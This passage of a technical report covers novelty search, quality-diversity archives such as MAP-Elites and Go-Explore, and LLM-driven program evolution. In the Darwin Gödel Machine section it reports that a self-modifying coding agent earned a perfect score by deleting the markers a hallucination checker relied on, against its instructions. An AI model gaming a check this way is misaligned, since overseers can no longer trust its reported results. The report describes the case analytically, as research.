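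| E | (1,3) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4 |

The two scores rank the robots in opposite order. Selection by distance favours A and B, which never left the start, while novelty favours E, the half-skilled robot that reached the end of the wall.

Suppose all five enter the archive, and in the next generation three robots stop at (1,3), one at (1,4) and one at (3,3). The robot at (1,4) has a novelty of 1 and the others have 0, so selection now favours going further round the wall. The same behaviour can therefore have high novelty in one generation and none in the next. Without the archive, the robot at the start, (3,3), would have the highest novelty, 2, because no other robot in the current population stopped near it.

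Lehman and Stanley describe the archive as a way to stop the search from going back over old ground. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* disputes this, arguing that the archive can also make backtracking possible, which is often useful. It says a key effect of the archive is to counteract biases in where the search explores, such as those caused by a poor measure of distance between behaviours. The archive doesn't seem to need a complete record. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest ones, the search still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs. The limit also stops the computation needed to compare each new robot with the archive from growing indefinitely.

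Rewarding novelty can be faster than trying every candidate because there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. In the small grid, the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves can end in at most 22 cells. In the larger maze that Sipper and colleagues used, there are infinitely many lists of 16 weights but at most 10,000 cells to stop in. Easy new behaviours soon run out. Once robots have stopped everywhere they can reach by driving straight ahead, they can only stop somewhere new by getting round an obstacle. A two-legged robot that has fallen over in every way it can must stay upright to do something new.

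Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search with NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder. NEAT starts with small networks, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. The search mutates the robots that stopped in the emptiest places, but it can't direct their offspring towards unexplored areas.

### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley compared rewarding novelty with rewarding closeness to the exit in two enclosed mazes, both with dead ends near the exit. In the harder maze, the search has to pass through areas of much lower fitness to reach the exit. They used NEAT with the same settings throughout and changed only the score that decided which robots reproduced. As a control, they gave robots random scores. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots, and a robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the exit.

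| Parents chosen by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Distance to exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, and scoring by distance needed about 56,000. Scoring by distance still did much better there than random scoring, so it gave the search useful guidance. On the hard maze, its success rate was no better than that of random scoring, which could mean that it misled the search or merely failed to guide it. The robots' stopping points suggest that it misled the search. In a typical run scored by distance, these points clustered around the dead ends, whereas novelty search spread them fairly evenly through the maze.

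NEAT already keeps its population of networks diverse by making similar networks share their fitness. This diversity was evidently not enough to get the robots past the dead ends while selection still favoured those that stopped close to the exit.

The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its controller coordinated six joint movements and could sense only whether each foot was on the ground. Nearly all random controllers fall over at once, so a score based on distance at first favours the ones that fall furthest. Novelty search used the robot's position at every second as the descriptor.

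Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from distance-based search. The best robots walked 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. Novelty search produced a repeating gait in 80% of its runs, while more than 40% of the distance-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

This comparison is less clean than the one in the mazes, because a robot could score highly on novelty by walking a long way. The descriptor squares the robot's offset from its starting point, and the distance between two descriptors is a sum of squared differences. Two robots that fall within a metre of the start can differ by at most 4 on any one of these numbers. A robot that walks ten metres in a straight line differs from both by about 10,000 on its last position alone. The goal isn't part of the formula, but the formula heavily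 rewards long walks once they occur. Novelty search also used the robot's position throughout the walk, whereas the distance score used only its start and end. Lehman and Stanley reply that adding this timing information to the distance score would have favoured a particular style of walking.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) also tested how the methods perform as difficulty increases, using 360 random mazes. An algorithm divided an empty area with a wall, left one gap in it, and repeated this in each part up to 50 times. There were four mazes for each length of shortest path, from about 10 squares to about 100. Small evolved programs, rather than neural networks, controlled the robots. The robots could turn, move forward, and check whether a wall was ahead or the exit lay in roughly that direction. Each method had ten runs on every maze, with 500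 programs per generation and at most 600 generations.

Novelty search solved significantly more of these mazes than either distance or random selection, and it benefited more from additional generations. All three methods did worse as the shortest path became longer, and above 80 squares none of them reliably solved more than a few mazes. Lehman and Stanley's doubts about reaching particular ambitious targets rest partly on this result. The time limit may also have contributed to the poor results on long paths, because a robot had only 200 steps, which leaves little time for turning or for mistakes on a path of 90 squares.

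Other groups have obtained similar results. Gravina and colleagues ran tests in four hand-designed mazes and 60 generated ones, mainly to promote their own method, surprise search. It predicts from recent generations where robots will stop and rewards those that stop elsewhere. Surprise search and novelty search both did better than rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal. By 2011, researchers had also used novelty search outside mazes, to evolve networks that learn during their lifetimes and to find hidden bugs in software models.

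### What the designer has to know

Novelty search doesn't use the location of the exit, but someone has to choose to describe robots by where they stop. This works well because the goal is a place. If robots were described by their number of left turns instead, a robot could keep being rewarded for novelty by spinning on the spot for a little longer each time.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, state that the designer must know which features of behaviour affect fitness, but not how they affect it. In the mazes, the distance score uses the robot's final position and the exit's location, while novelty uses only the final position. So novelty search requires less knowledge, at least for this task.

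The choice of descriptor can greatly affect the search, as Kistemaker and Whiteson showed with a simple task. The search had to move a point from one corner of a 100 by 100 grid to the opposite corner through small random changes. With the point's position as the descriptor, this took 63,440 candidates on average. They then changed the descriptor to treat certain pairs of positions as the same, as if the grid were folded.

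Folding it along the diagonal from start to goal paired positions that were equally far from the goal. This left only about half as many behaviours to explore, and the average fell to 27,427 candidates. Folding it along the other diagonal left the same number of behaviours but made the goal count as the same place as the start, and only 6 of 70 runs found the goal within two million candidates.

Irrelevant features in the descriptor also did harm. In another version, each candidate had four points but only one mattered. Including all four raised the number of possible behaviours from $10^4$ to $10^{16}$, and 29 of 70 runs failed.

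Kistemaker and Whiteson explain that a descriptor should group candidates whose descendants have similar chances of reaching high fitness. Nobody can calculate these chances for a realistic problem, and anyone who could would already know the solution, which is the same drawback that remaining path length had. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may in general be as hard as solving the original problem, and note the irony that a method built to ignore fitness needs knowledge so closely connected to it.

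Their results also show that it is hard to predict which descriptor will work. In a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, they expected the final position alone to work better than eight positions recorded along the way, but it worked much worse. They suspect that many different robots got stuck at nearly the same points in the corridors, so the final position did not distinguish good parents from bad ones.

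But a very rough descriptor can still work. Lehman and Stanley laid grids of 24 different sizes over their hard maze and recorded only which square each robot stopped in. All but four of the 960 runs found a solution within 500,000 robots. Runs with the slowest grid, which had 16 squares, took about 117,000 robots on average, roughly three times as many as runs with exact positions.

They also tried using the distance to the exit as the descriptor, so that a robot was rewarded for stopping at an unusual distance, near or far. This needs no more knowledge than ordinary fitness does, and it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The small grid shows why it works only partly. A robot that goes round the end of the wall to (1,4) and then (1,5) is at distances of 3 and 2, which earlier robots already reached at (2,3) and (3,3), so those two steps of the correct route earn nothing.

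A designer can choose a workable descriptor for a robot in a maze without knowing the route. Choosing one for Toffoli's evolved camera would be much harder, because it is unclear which properties of a heap of glass and metal to compare.

### Too many new things to do

Lehman and Stanley tested whether novelty search still works when the descriptor has many numbers and so allows a vast range of behaviours. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run, which gave 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They think this was because NEAT reaches simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

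Kistemaker and Whiteson offer another explanation, which is that a robot's earlier positions in the hard maze are closely correlated with its final one, so recording them adds little information. In the medium maze, where the correlation was weaker, the search did better with the final position alone than with eight positions. The number of different things a robot can do therefore seems to matter more than how many numbers describe each one.

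Removing two of the hard maze's outer walls had a much bigger effect. Robots could now drive out into an unlimited empty area, where a slight change of direction was enough to stop somewhere new, so they no longer had to learn to get round walls. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal didn't help either, as distance-based search solved it in 2 of 100 runs, which isn't a significant difference.

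Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search suits tasks in which something outside the algorithm, such as walls or the physics of a robot's body, limits what candidates can do. They mention pattern classification as a task without such limits. A classifier can label a set of pictures in a huge number of new ways, almost all useless.

Their remedy, from 2010, is minimal criteria novelty search, which gives a novelty of zero to any candidate that fails to meet some minimum requirement, such as staying inside the open maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson note that this can speed up the search, but does so by using knowledge of the task to reduce the number of behaviours. The requirement must also be easy enough for some early candidates to meet. If none do, they all score zero and the bootstrap problem returns.

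### Whether novelty is an objective

Some critics say that novelty search just has a different objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty doesn't favour any particular place. Novelty depends on what the search has already found, so it changes as the search proceeds, and it has little to do with what the experimenter wants.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the goal from the objective function. Novelty serves as an objective function because selection favours higher values of it, although those values change during the run. But it doesn't measure the goal. Sipper, Urbanowicz and Moore proposed roughly this separation in their editorial. Novelty search uses novelty to guide the search and a pass/fail check at the exit to recognise the solution. It needs both, because the check gives no guidance before a solution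 is found, and novelty can't show that the search has finished.

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty Search* that in the long run the method behaves like drawing behaviours uniformly at random. This is very different from random search, which draws candidates at random. In the small grid, finding the exit by guessing six moves takes 2,048 attempts on average. If one could instead draw the stopping place uniformly from the 22 cells, it would take an average of 22 attempts.

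Nobody can sample behaviours directly, because the program has to build a controller and run it to find out what it does. Novelty search only approaches this even spread, and doing so takes many failed attempts, so the real saving is smaller than these numbers indicate. The theory also fits the results from the open maze, where robots can stop anywhere in a huge empty area. The exit is a tiny fraction of that area, so an even spread of stopping places seldom includes it.

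Unlike uniform random draws, novelty search also favours individuals whose offspring vary widely in behaviour, as Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*. If a controller's offspring all stop in the same corner of a maze, they soon stop being novel, while a controller whose offspring stop all over the maze keeps producing new parents. This pressure towards evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation, appeared even when the range of behaviours was limited.

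### Staying at the goal once the search has found it

Novelty search does not reward a solution for being good, so it can lose one it has found. When the first robot reaches the exit, stopping there is new and gets a high score. A few generations later, stopping there is one of the most familiar behaviours, and selection favours robots that stop elsewhere. This doesn't matter in the maze, because the program ends the run at the first success, but it does matter when the goal is to do something as well as possible, such as walking further or using less energy.

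Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then improving it with an ordinary objective function. Once the robot is past the dead ends, distance to the exit may be a good guide. Another option is to use novelty and fitness together as two separate scores, which Mouret tried in 2009 on the same maze task. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the combination found more exact ones.

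Woolley and Stanley object that adding a deceptive objective back to the search also brings back the deception. This is a serious problem if the two scores are added together, because a large enough weight on distance would again favour robots behind the wall. Keeping the scores separate makes the problem less serious. In the small grid, robot E has the worst distance but the best novelty, so no other robot dominates it, and a search that keeps non-dominated candidates will keep E. Part of the search still goes to robots at the wall, which may be why Mouret's combination was slower. Quality-diversity methods avoid some of the competition between different behaviours by comparing fitness only among candidates that behave alike.

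Novelty search does not fix misspecification, because it relies on a separate check to determine success. If that check counts one of Krcah's somersaulting poles as a jumper, or an empty list as a sorted one, the search will stop there. Novelty search may even find such false solutions sooner, because it tries many unusual behaviours.

### A bad measure or a bad goal

Because NEAT solved the hard maze once they changed the reward, Lehman and Stanley conclude that the fault lies in pursuing the objective itself. They end the paper with a paradox: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Yet they warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search, and say their point is that searches can use information other than progress towards an objective.

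The experiments support the cautious version. They compared novelty with one measure of progress, the straight-line distance to the exit, in a maze designed to make that measure fail. Remaining path length also measures progress towards the exit, and a hill climber using it in the small grid gets there in six moves. That climber pursues the goal just as single-mindedly as one using straight-line distance. The fault was in the distance measure, so comparing it with novelty can't show that having a goal was the mistake.

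Lehman and Stanley could answer that this distinction is of little practical use. For an ambitious goal, nobody knows the remaining path, so pursuing the goal means following a poor measure of it. The random mazes partly support this, because searching by distance handled harder mazes less well than novelty search did. But the quality of the available measure depends on the problem. In a maze without internal walls, reducing the distance to the exit leads straight there, while novelty search would waste time exploring the other corners. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that such cases must exist.

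Ignoring a bad measure does not always work, since both methods failed in the open maze. Novelty is still easy to try when a search keeps getting stuck, because the designer only has to change the score.

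## Keeping many partial solutions as starting points

Scoring by distance made every robot in the maze compete with every other, so the half-skilled robot at the end of the wall lost to robots that had never left the start. A search can still use the distance score and keep that robot if it compares each robot only with others that behave similarly. The robot then stays in the search until a similar one scores better. Researchers call such methods quality-diversity algorithms because they look for the best candidate of each kind instead of a single best one.

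### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, one of the simplest of these algorithms. The designer chooses a score and a behaviour descriptor, then divides the possible values of each number in the descriptor into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a bin. Mouret and Clune call it a "cell", but this report uses "bin" because the maze already has cells. For robot bodies, the score might be speed, and each bin might combine a range of heights with a range of weights.

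The program generates some random candidates and keeps the best one in each bin. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled bin at random.
2. Make a randomly changed copy of the candidate in it.
3. Run the copy to find out its score and its bin.
4. Keep the copy if its bin is empty or if it scores better than the bin's occupant, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.

A fast, light robot therefore never displaces a slow, heavy one.

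In the small walled grid, let each column be a bin and the score be the city-block distance to the exit. Each candidate is a position, and each change moves the robot one cell. These steps take the robot round the wall.

| Parent | Copy | Copy's distance | Occupant of the copy's column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | (2,3) | 3 | none | kept |
| (2,3) | (1,3) | 4 | none | kept |
| (1,3) | (1,4) | 3 | (1,3), distance 4 | replaces it |
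| (1,4) | (1,5) | 2 | (1,4), distance 3 | replaces it |
| (1,5) | (2,5) | 1 | (2,3), distance 3 | replaces it |
| (2,5) | (3,5) | 0 | (3,3), distance 2 | replaces it |

The starting position stays in the archive until the last step. Its distance of 2 is better than those of the first three copies, but they remain because they are in other columns. A real run would also make many useless moves between these steps. Once all five bins are full, the program picks a particular parent and direction only once in 20 tries on average.

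If the bins are rows instead of columns, the search fails. The cells to the left and right of the start are in the same row and further from the exit, so the program discards both. It can fill the two rows below by moving straight down, but it discards every sideways step from there for the same reason. After that, the archive stops changing. Columns work because the detour goes sideways, and the designer would have to know or guess that.

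The 20-bit trap shows how much a good choice of bins can help. If each number of ones has its own bin and each change flips one random bit, the search finds the string of all ones within about 1,200 evaluations on average, compared with a million for random draws and 11 million for hill climbing with restarts. All the strings in a bin have the same score, so this success comes from the decision to group strings by their number of ones, and the score plays no part in it.

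Some bins may stay empty, either because no candidate can behave that way or because the search never finds one. The program can't aim at an empty bin, but it can fill one by changing a candidate from a distant bin. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each bin than separate searches aimed at one bin each. Evidently, it helped to build on candidates from other bins. Mouret and Clune describe their own experiments as preliminary.

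### When the bins have little to do with the goal

In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) tested how much the descriptor matters. They ran 15 versions of search on three mazes, 20 times each. Each maze had several routes to the exit, and two, the "gauntlets", also had a series of large dead ends and a strict time limit.

One descriptor was where the robot stopped. The other was the compass direction it mostly faced in each fifth of its run, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ bins. A search can fill all of these bins without any robot reaching the exit, so the second descriptor is poorly aligned with the goal.

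On both gauntlets, every version that used only the directions was significantly worse at solving the maze than an ordinary search scored by distance. On the harder gauntlet, only one of these versions found any solutions, with two in 20 runs. All the versions that used stopping places, alone or with directions, did significantly better than the ordinary search.

Dividing the robots by direction didn't remove the deception, because within each bin the distance score still favoured robots in the dead ends. This happened even in the easiest maze. Three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs there filled every bin, but many of the robots in those bins were driving around inside the main dead end.

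The success of describing robots by where they stop is better evidence for that descriptor than for keeping the distance score. Robots that stop in the same place are equally far from the exit, so competition among them on that score has almost no effect. The best quality-diversity version on the harder gauntlet was novelty search with local competition, which rewards a robot both for novelty and for outscoring the 20 robots most similar to it. Its lead over plain novelty search could be due to chance (p = 0.093).

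Competition within a bin can also discard stepping stones. Pugh and colleagues gave each bin a second slot, which a lower-scoring robot had a 30% chance of taking. When robots were binned by where they stopped, this version of MAP-Elites did significantly better than the standard one on both gauntlets.

Designers often choose a poorly aligned descriptor on purpose, because they want variety in something like the number of legs, which has little to do with walking well. Pugh and colleagues recommend using two descriptors at once in such cases. One version keeps two separate sets of bins, and a new robot can enter either or both. One of the combined methods was among the best on all three mazes at collecting a good robot for each sequence of directions, but using stopping places alone as the descriptor worked better for reaching the exit of the hardest maze.

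Merging the two descriptors into one would take far more memory. If the maze had 100 stopping places, combining them with 1,024 sequences of directions would make 102,400 bins. Each additional feature would multiply the number of bins again.

Adding bins also increases the number of evaluations needed. MAP-Elites gives every filled bin the same chance of supplying a parent, whether or not its candidate is a useful one. If 1,024 bins are full and only one contains a useful parent, the program uses that parent about once in 1,024 evaluations. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that the algorithm needs many evaluations and try to reduce the number by using what the best candidates in different bins have in common.

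A designer can test a descriptor before relying on it. Pugh and colleagues suggest running novelty search with that descriptor alone and checking whether it does better than a search scored by distance. This requires an extra search but can be done without a known solution.

### Going back before exploring

In reinforcement learning, the best-known use of such an archive is Go-Explore, which its developers tested on Atari video games. Most earlier methods had failed at two of these, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, because their rewards are sparse. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that those methods lost track of promising places and kept trying random actions on the way back to them. If a place is 100 correct actions from the start and a learner replaces 5% of its actions with random ones, it will get there without any random action in only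 0.6% of its attempts.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations in the game, sorted into bins, with the sequence of actions that led to each. The program picks a bin, returns to the stored situation without exploring on the way, and then takes up to 100 random actions. It adds any new bins it reaches to the archive and replaces an old entry if it finds a higher score or a shorter route. In the small maze, this would be like putting the robot back at the end of the wall instead of hoping that it drives there again.

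Returning took no skill in the main experiments. The program saved the complete state of the game simulator and restored it later.

The basic version makes its bins from the screen. It shrinks each image and reduces its shades of grey, and images that then look identical share a bin. If the images are too coarse, new places don't look new. If they are too detailed, almost every image gets its own bin and the archive becomes unmanageably large. The program therefore keeps adjusting the level of detail to maximise

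$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{|n/T-1|+1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of bins that a sample of recent images fills, $T$ is a target number, and $H$ measures how evenly the images are spread over the bins. This is a second objective function, used only to choose the descriptor.

A stored sequence of actions may fail if the game responds slightly differently the next time, so in a second phase the researchers trained a neural network on the best sequences while adding randomness to the game. They tested the network with the same randomness and without restoring the simulator. The table gives average scores from 2020.

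| Player | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, bins from the screen image | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, bins from knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Same kind of bins, no restoring of the simulator | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The bins based on knowledge of the game used the character's room and position and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, also the level and the keys held. There, they raised Go-Explore's score about 40-fold, to above the human world record of 1.2 million. Part of the increase came from choosing better starting points, since the program could now favour places with unexplored neighbours. With bins from the screen image, Go-Explore only just beat the average human at *Pitfall*.

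Restoring the simulator to an earlier state is a big advantage in training, which is impossible with a real robot and its surroundings. But it isn't enough by itself. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, notes that classical planning algorithms such as UCT, which also rely on a simulator, score 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* because the game has too many states.

For the last row of the table, the researchers trained a network to return to the chosen bin by playing the game. This version still beat the earlier algorithms easily, so the method doesn't depend on restoring the simulator. But it did use knowledge of the game, and no row shows Go-Explore with neither simulator restoring nor game knowledge. Its much lower score in *Montezuma's Revenge* may be partly because training ended while performance was still rising.

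A fairer test of the bins used a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for success. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves. A rival method used the same bins and rewarded visits to rarely seen ones, but it never earned the reward for placing the object, even with 50 times as much experience. The bins alone therefore can't explain the result, although only Go-Explore could restore the simulator here too.

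### A coding agent that modifies itself

More recent systems replace random mutation with a language model, which can propose sensible changes to a program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this to a coding agent that edits its own code. The language model stayed fixed, so the search could change only the agent's tools and working methods.

The archive has no bins. It keeps every agent that can still edit code, however badly it scores. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its test problems and already has $n$ working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

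$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves half of the problems and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After nine offspring, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an agent that solves 20% and has no offspring. Good agents get more attempts at first, but the search gradually shifts to agents with few offspring.

Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also ran three reduced versions. The table shows results on the smaller sets of problems they used to compare the methods.

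| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Comparing the full method with the version that has no archive exaggerates the archive's value. That version continues from the latest agent even when an earlier one was better, so it loses good agents as well as stepping stones. The version that always modifies the best agent is a fairer comparison, and it scores about ten points lower than the full method on SWE-bench. On Polyglot the gap is only four problems out of 50, but three runs of the full method averaged 40.7% with little variation. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent also includes two agents that scored worse than their parents, and a search that always modified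 the best agent would not have built on either.

Part of the measured gain was probably luck. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 problems used during the search but only 30.7% of the full set, while the original agent solved about 14% of both. The Polyglot improvement also depended on the language model. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to either of two versions of Claude, the evolved agent beat the original by only about one percentage point. The SWE-bench agent transferred much better, solving 59.5% of problems with a newer Claude model, compared with 19% for the original.

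Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Most of the work in such a search is testing the agents, and when weak agents can also be used as starting points, some of that time goes to lineages that produce no useful improvement.

An archive doesn't correct a misspecified score either. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent's language model from inventing the results of tools that it hadn't run. The program recorded each real tool call with special markers, and a checker treated any markers in the model's own text as signs of a fake. One agent earned a perfect score of 2 after two modifications by removing the markers from the log, against its instructions, so that the checker could no longer detect anything. It did this even though the agents couldn't see the checking code, and such cheating was more frequent when they could.

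Another agent in the archive had reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67. A search that returned only its best-scoring candidate would have returned the agent that cheated. The archive kept the better solution, but someone had to read the code to recognise it.

Choosing parents by their own scores has another weakness, because a poor agent can have excellent descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This measure is closer to what makes an agent a good stepping stone, but the search can estimate it only after producing and testing some descendants.

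### Does the archive help when a language model writes the changes?

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for programs that solve mathematical and engineering problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model modifies some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the program database uses methods such as MAP-Elites or "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately.

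*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known matrix multiplication method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. For 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice.

These results don't show how much the archive contributed. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) tests this in a similar system by replacing the bins and islands with a single queue ordered by score. The results were noticeably weaker, just as the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when it always modified its best agent.

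*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. The first samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second prompts the model for new programs by showing it a random selection of programs from the previous round that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Each method had a budget of \$20 per problem, the same minimal instructions and models from the same family.

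Across the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and did worse on five. The method with rounds did better on four, tied on two and did worse on three. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences mean little. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another evolutionary system, reports beating ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. That result is less impressive if a method that doesn't select by score can do about as well.

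These findings are compatible with the two tests of greedy selection. The method with rounds has no bins, but it doesn't discard low-scoring programs either. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from not always building on the current best program, and a random choice achieves that more simply than a complicated archive. The studies used different systems and problems, so this is only a plausible reading.

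The choice of bins may be another reason elaborate archives add little. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms, sorts programs by their length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population's. Neither feature is a good guide to whether a program contains a useful idea. Both are more like the compass directions Pugh and colleagues used than the stopping places.

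One problem in Gideoni and colleagues' set does suggest that a longer search matters. The task is to find as many 11-dimensional vectors as possible that meet a certain condition. AlphaEvolve had found 593, while both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so its archive may not be the reason it found more.

Expert help can easily distort such comparisons. On the problem of packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found the best reported value in all three runs when its instructions contained hints, but in only one of three runs without them.

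Changing the problem's formulation made more difference than changing the search. For an inequality where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimise and allowed a wider class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482 at the same cost of \$20, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. People had to devise the new formulation, because none of these systems changes the function it is given to optimise.

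## Searching for the objective function itself

Distance, novelty and the various extra rewards were all chosen by a person. The 2018 editorial suggested letting a program search for the objective function as well as the solution, and Sipper and colleagues tried this on two mazes a year later.

### Evolving controllers and functions side by side

Their algorithm, SAFE (Solution and Fitness Evolution), keeps two populations. One contains 200 robot controllers, each a list of 16 numbers. The other contains 200 objective functions, each consisting of two weights, $a$ and $b$, between 0 and 1. A function gives a robot the score

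$$\frac{a}{d}+b\,\rho,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the robot's stopping point to the exit and $\rho$ is the novelty of that stopping point. All 200 functions score every robot, and the highest of these scores becomes the robot's fitness.

SAFE must also give each objective function a fitness. It again uses novelty, measured by comparing the functions' two weights, so the robots' results don't affect which functions survive.

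Each method was run 500 times on each maze, and a run succeeded if a robot stopped within two cells of the exit. Each run of random search tested 100,000 random controllers, as many as a full evolutionary run. The last row of the table is a control, in which the standard algorithm used SAFE's formula with both weights fixed at 0.5.

| Method | First maze, runs solved | Second maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
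| Distance to exit | 0 | 0 |
| Random search | 9 | 0 |
| Novelty search | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| SAFE's formula with fixed, equal weights | 307 | 17 |

On the first maze, random search succeeded nine times and evolution scored by distance never did. That difference is unlikely to be chance, so the distance score seems to have led the search in the wrong direction there. SAFE and novelty search both clearly avoided this problem, and SAFE's small lead over novelty search could be chance on both mazes.

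### Whether evolving the functions helped

The control did about as well as SAFE without evolving any functions, and the gap between 307 and 328 could be due to chance. Sipper and colleagues point out that SAFE had the harder task, because it had to find its function while the control was given one. But SAFE's rule for combining the scores makes finding that function almost automatic.

Suppose a robot stops ten cells from the exit and has a novelty of 4. A function with both weights at 1 gives it 4.1, one that counts only novelty gives it 4, and one that counts only distance gives it 0.1. The robot's fitness is the highest of these scores, 4.1. Neither part of the score can be negative, so a function with larger weights gives every robot a higher score. Once the population of 200 functions contains one with both weights close to 1, that function determines nearly every robot's fitness. Such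 a function soon appears, because selection for novelty spreads the functions over all possible pairs of weights, including the extremes.

Selection among the robots depends only on their ranking, and setting both weights to 1 gives the same ranking as setting both to 0.5. So SAFE is very nearly the control with an extra population added.

The weights of the successful functions fit this explanation. On the first maze, $a$ averaged 0.85 and $b$ averaged 0.99, and the values on the second were similar. Sipper and colleagues interpret this as a fairly even balance between seeking the goal and seeking novelty, but the two parts of the score are on very different scales. A robot that has not solved the maze is at least three cells from the exit, so the distance part of its score is at most one third. The novelty part is an average distance in cells and can easily be 4 or more. Unless the program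 rescales novelty, which the paper does not mention, novelty decides most comparisons between robots. SAFE, its control and novelty search are then nearly the same search, which would explain why they solved similar numbers of mazes.

The experiment is therefore further evidence that rewarding novelty helps in deceptive mazes, but it doesn't show that evolving the functions contributed anything. A better test would remove the shortcut, for example by ranking the robots separately under each function and choosing some parents from each ranking. A function that favoured unusual robots could then affect the search even if its weights were small.

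### SAFE on problems with two scores

In a second paper from 2019, Sipper and colleagues applied SAFE to four standard test problems, ZDT1 to ZDT4. Each candidate is a list of 30 numbers with two scores, both to be minimised, and the task is to find the whole trade-off front. Each objective function is now a pair of weights for the two scores. A separate list records every non-dominated candidate found during the run but does not affect selection.

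On ZDT1, the average distance from points on the true front to the nearest candidate on the list was 0.0002 for SAFE, compared with 0.0028 for the best result in two recent studies of other methods. SAFE's average was also smaller on ZDT2 and ZDT4, but almost nine times as large on ZDT3.

Part of SAFE's advantage may come from the length of its list. A hundred evenly spaced points exactly on the true front of ZDT1 would still have an average distance of about 0.004, because most of the front falls in the gaps between them. SAFE can draw its list from up to 1.5 million candidates per run. A fair comparison would give every method a list of the same length.

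The highest-score rule also causes a new problem by favouring candidates at the ends of the front. The weights now add up to 1, and a candidate's fitness is one divided by its lowest weighted average. A function can put nearly all its weight on one score, so a candidate gets a very high fitness if either of its scores is close to zero. On ZDT1, a candidate in the middle of the true front scores 0.38 on both and has a fitness of about 2.6, while one near an end, with scores of 0.01 and 0.9, can have a fitness of almost 100. Sipper and colleagues had expected the variety of weights to encourage solutions all along the front. The list did cover the full front, but without a control that used fixed or random weights, we can't tell whether evolving the weights helped.

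### What can judge a function

SAFE selects functions by how different they are because Sipper and colleagues couldn't find a better way to judge them. They first tried favouring functions whose scores correlated with the robots' distance to the exit, but this brought back the local optima that had trapped the standard algorithm.

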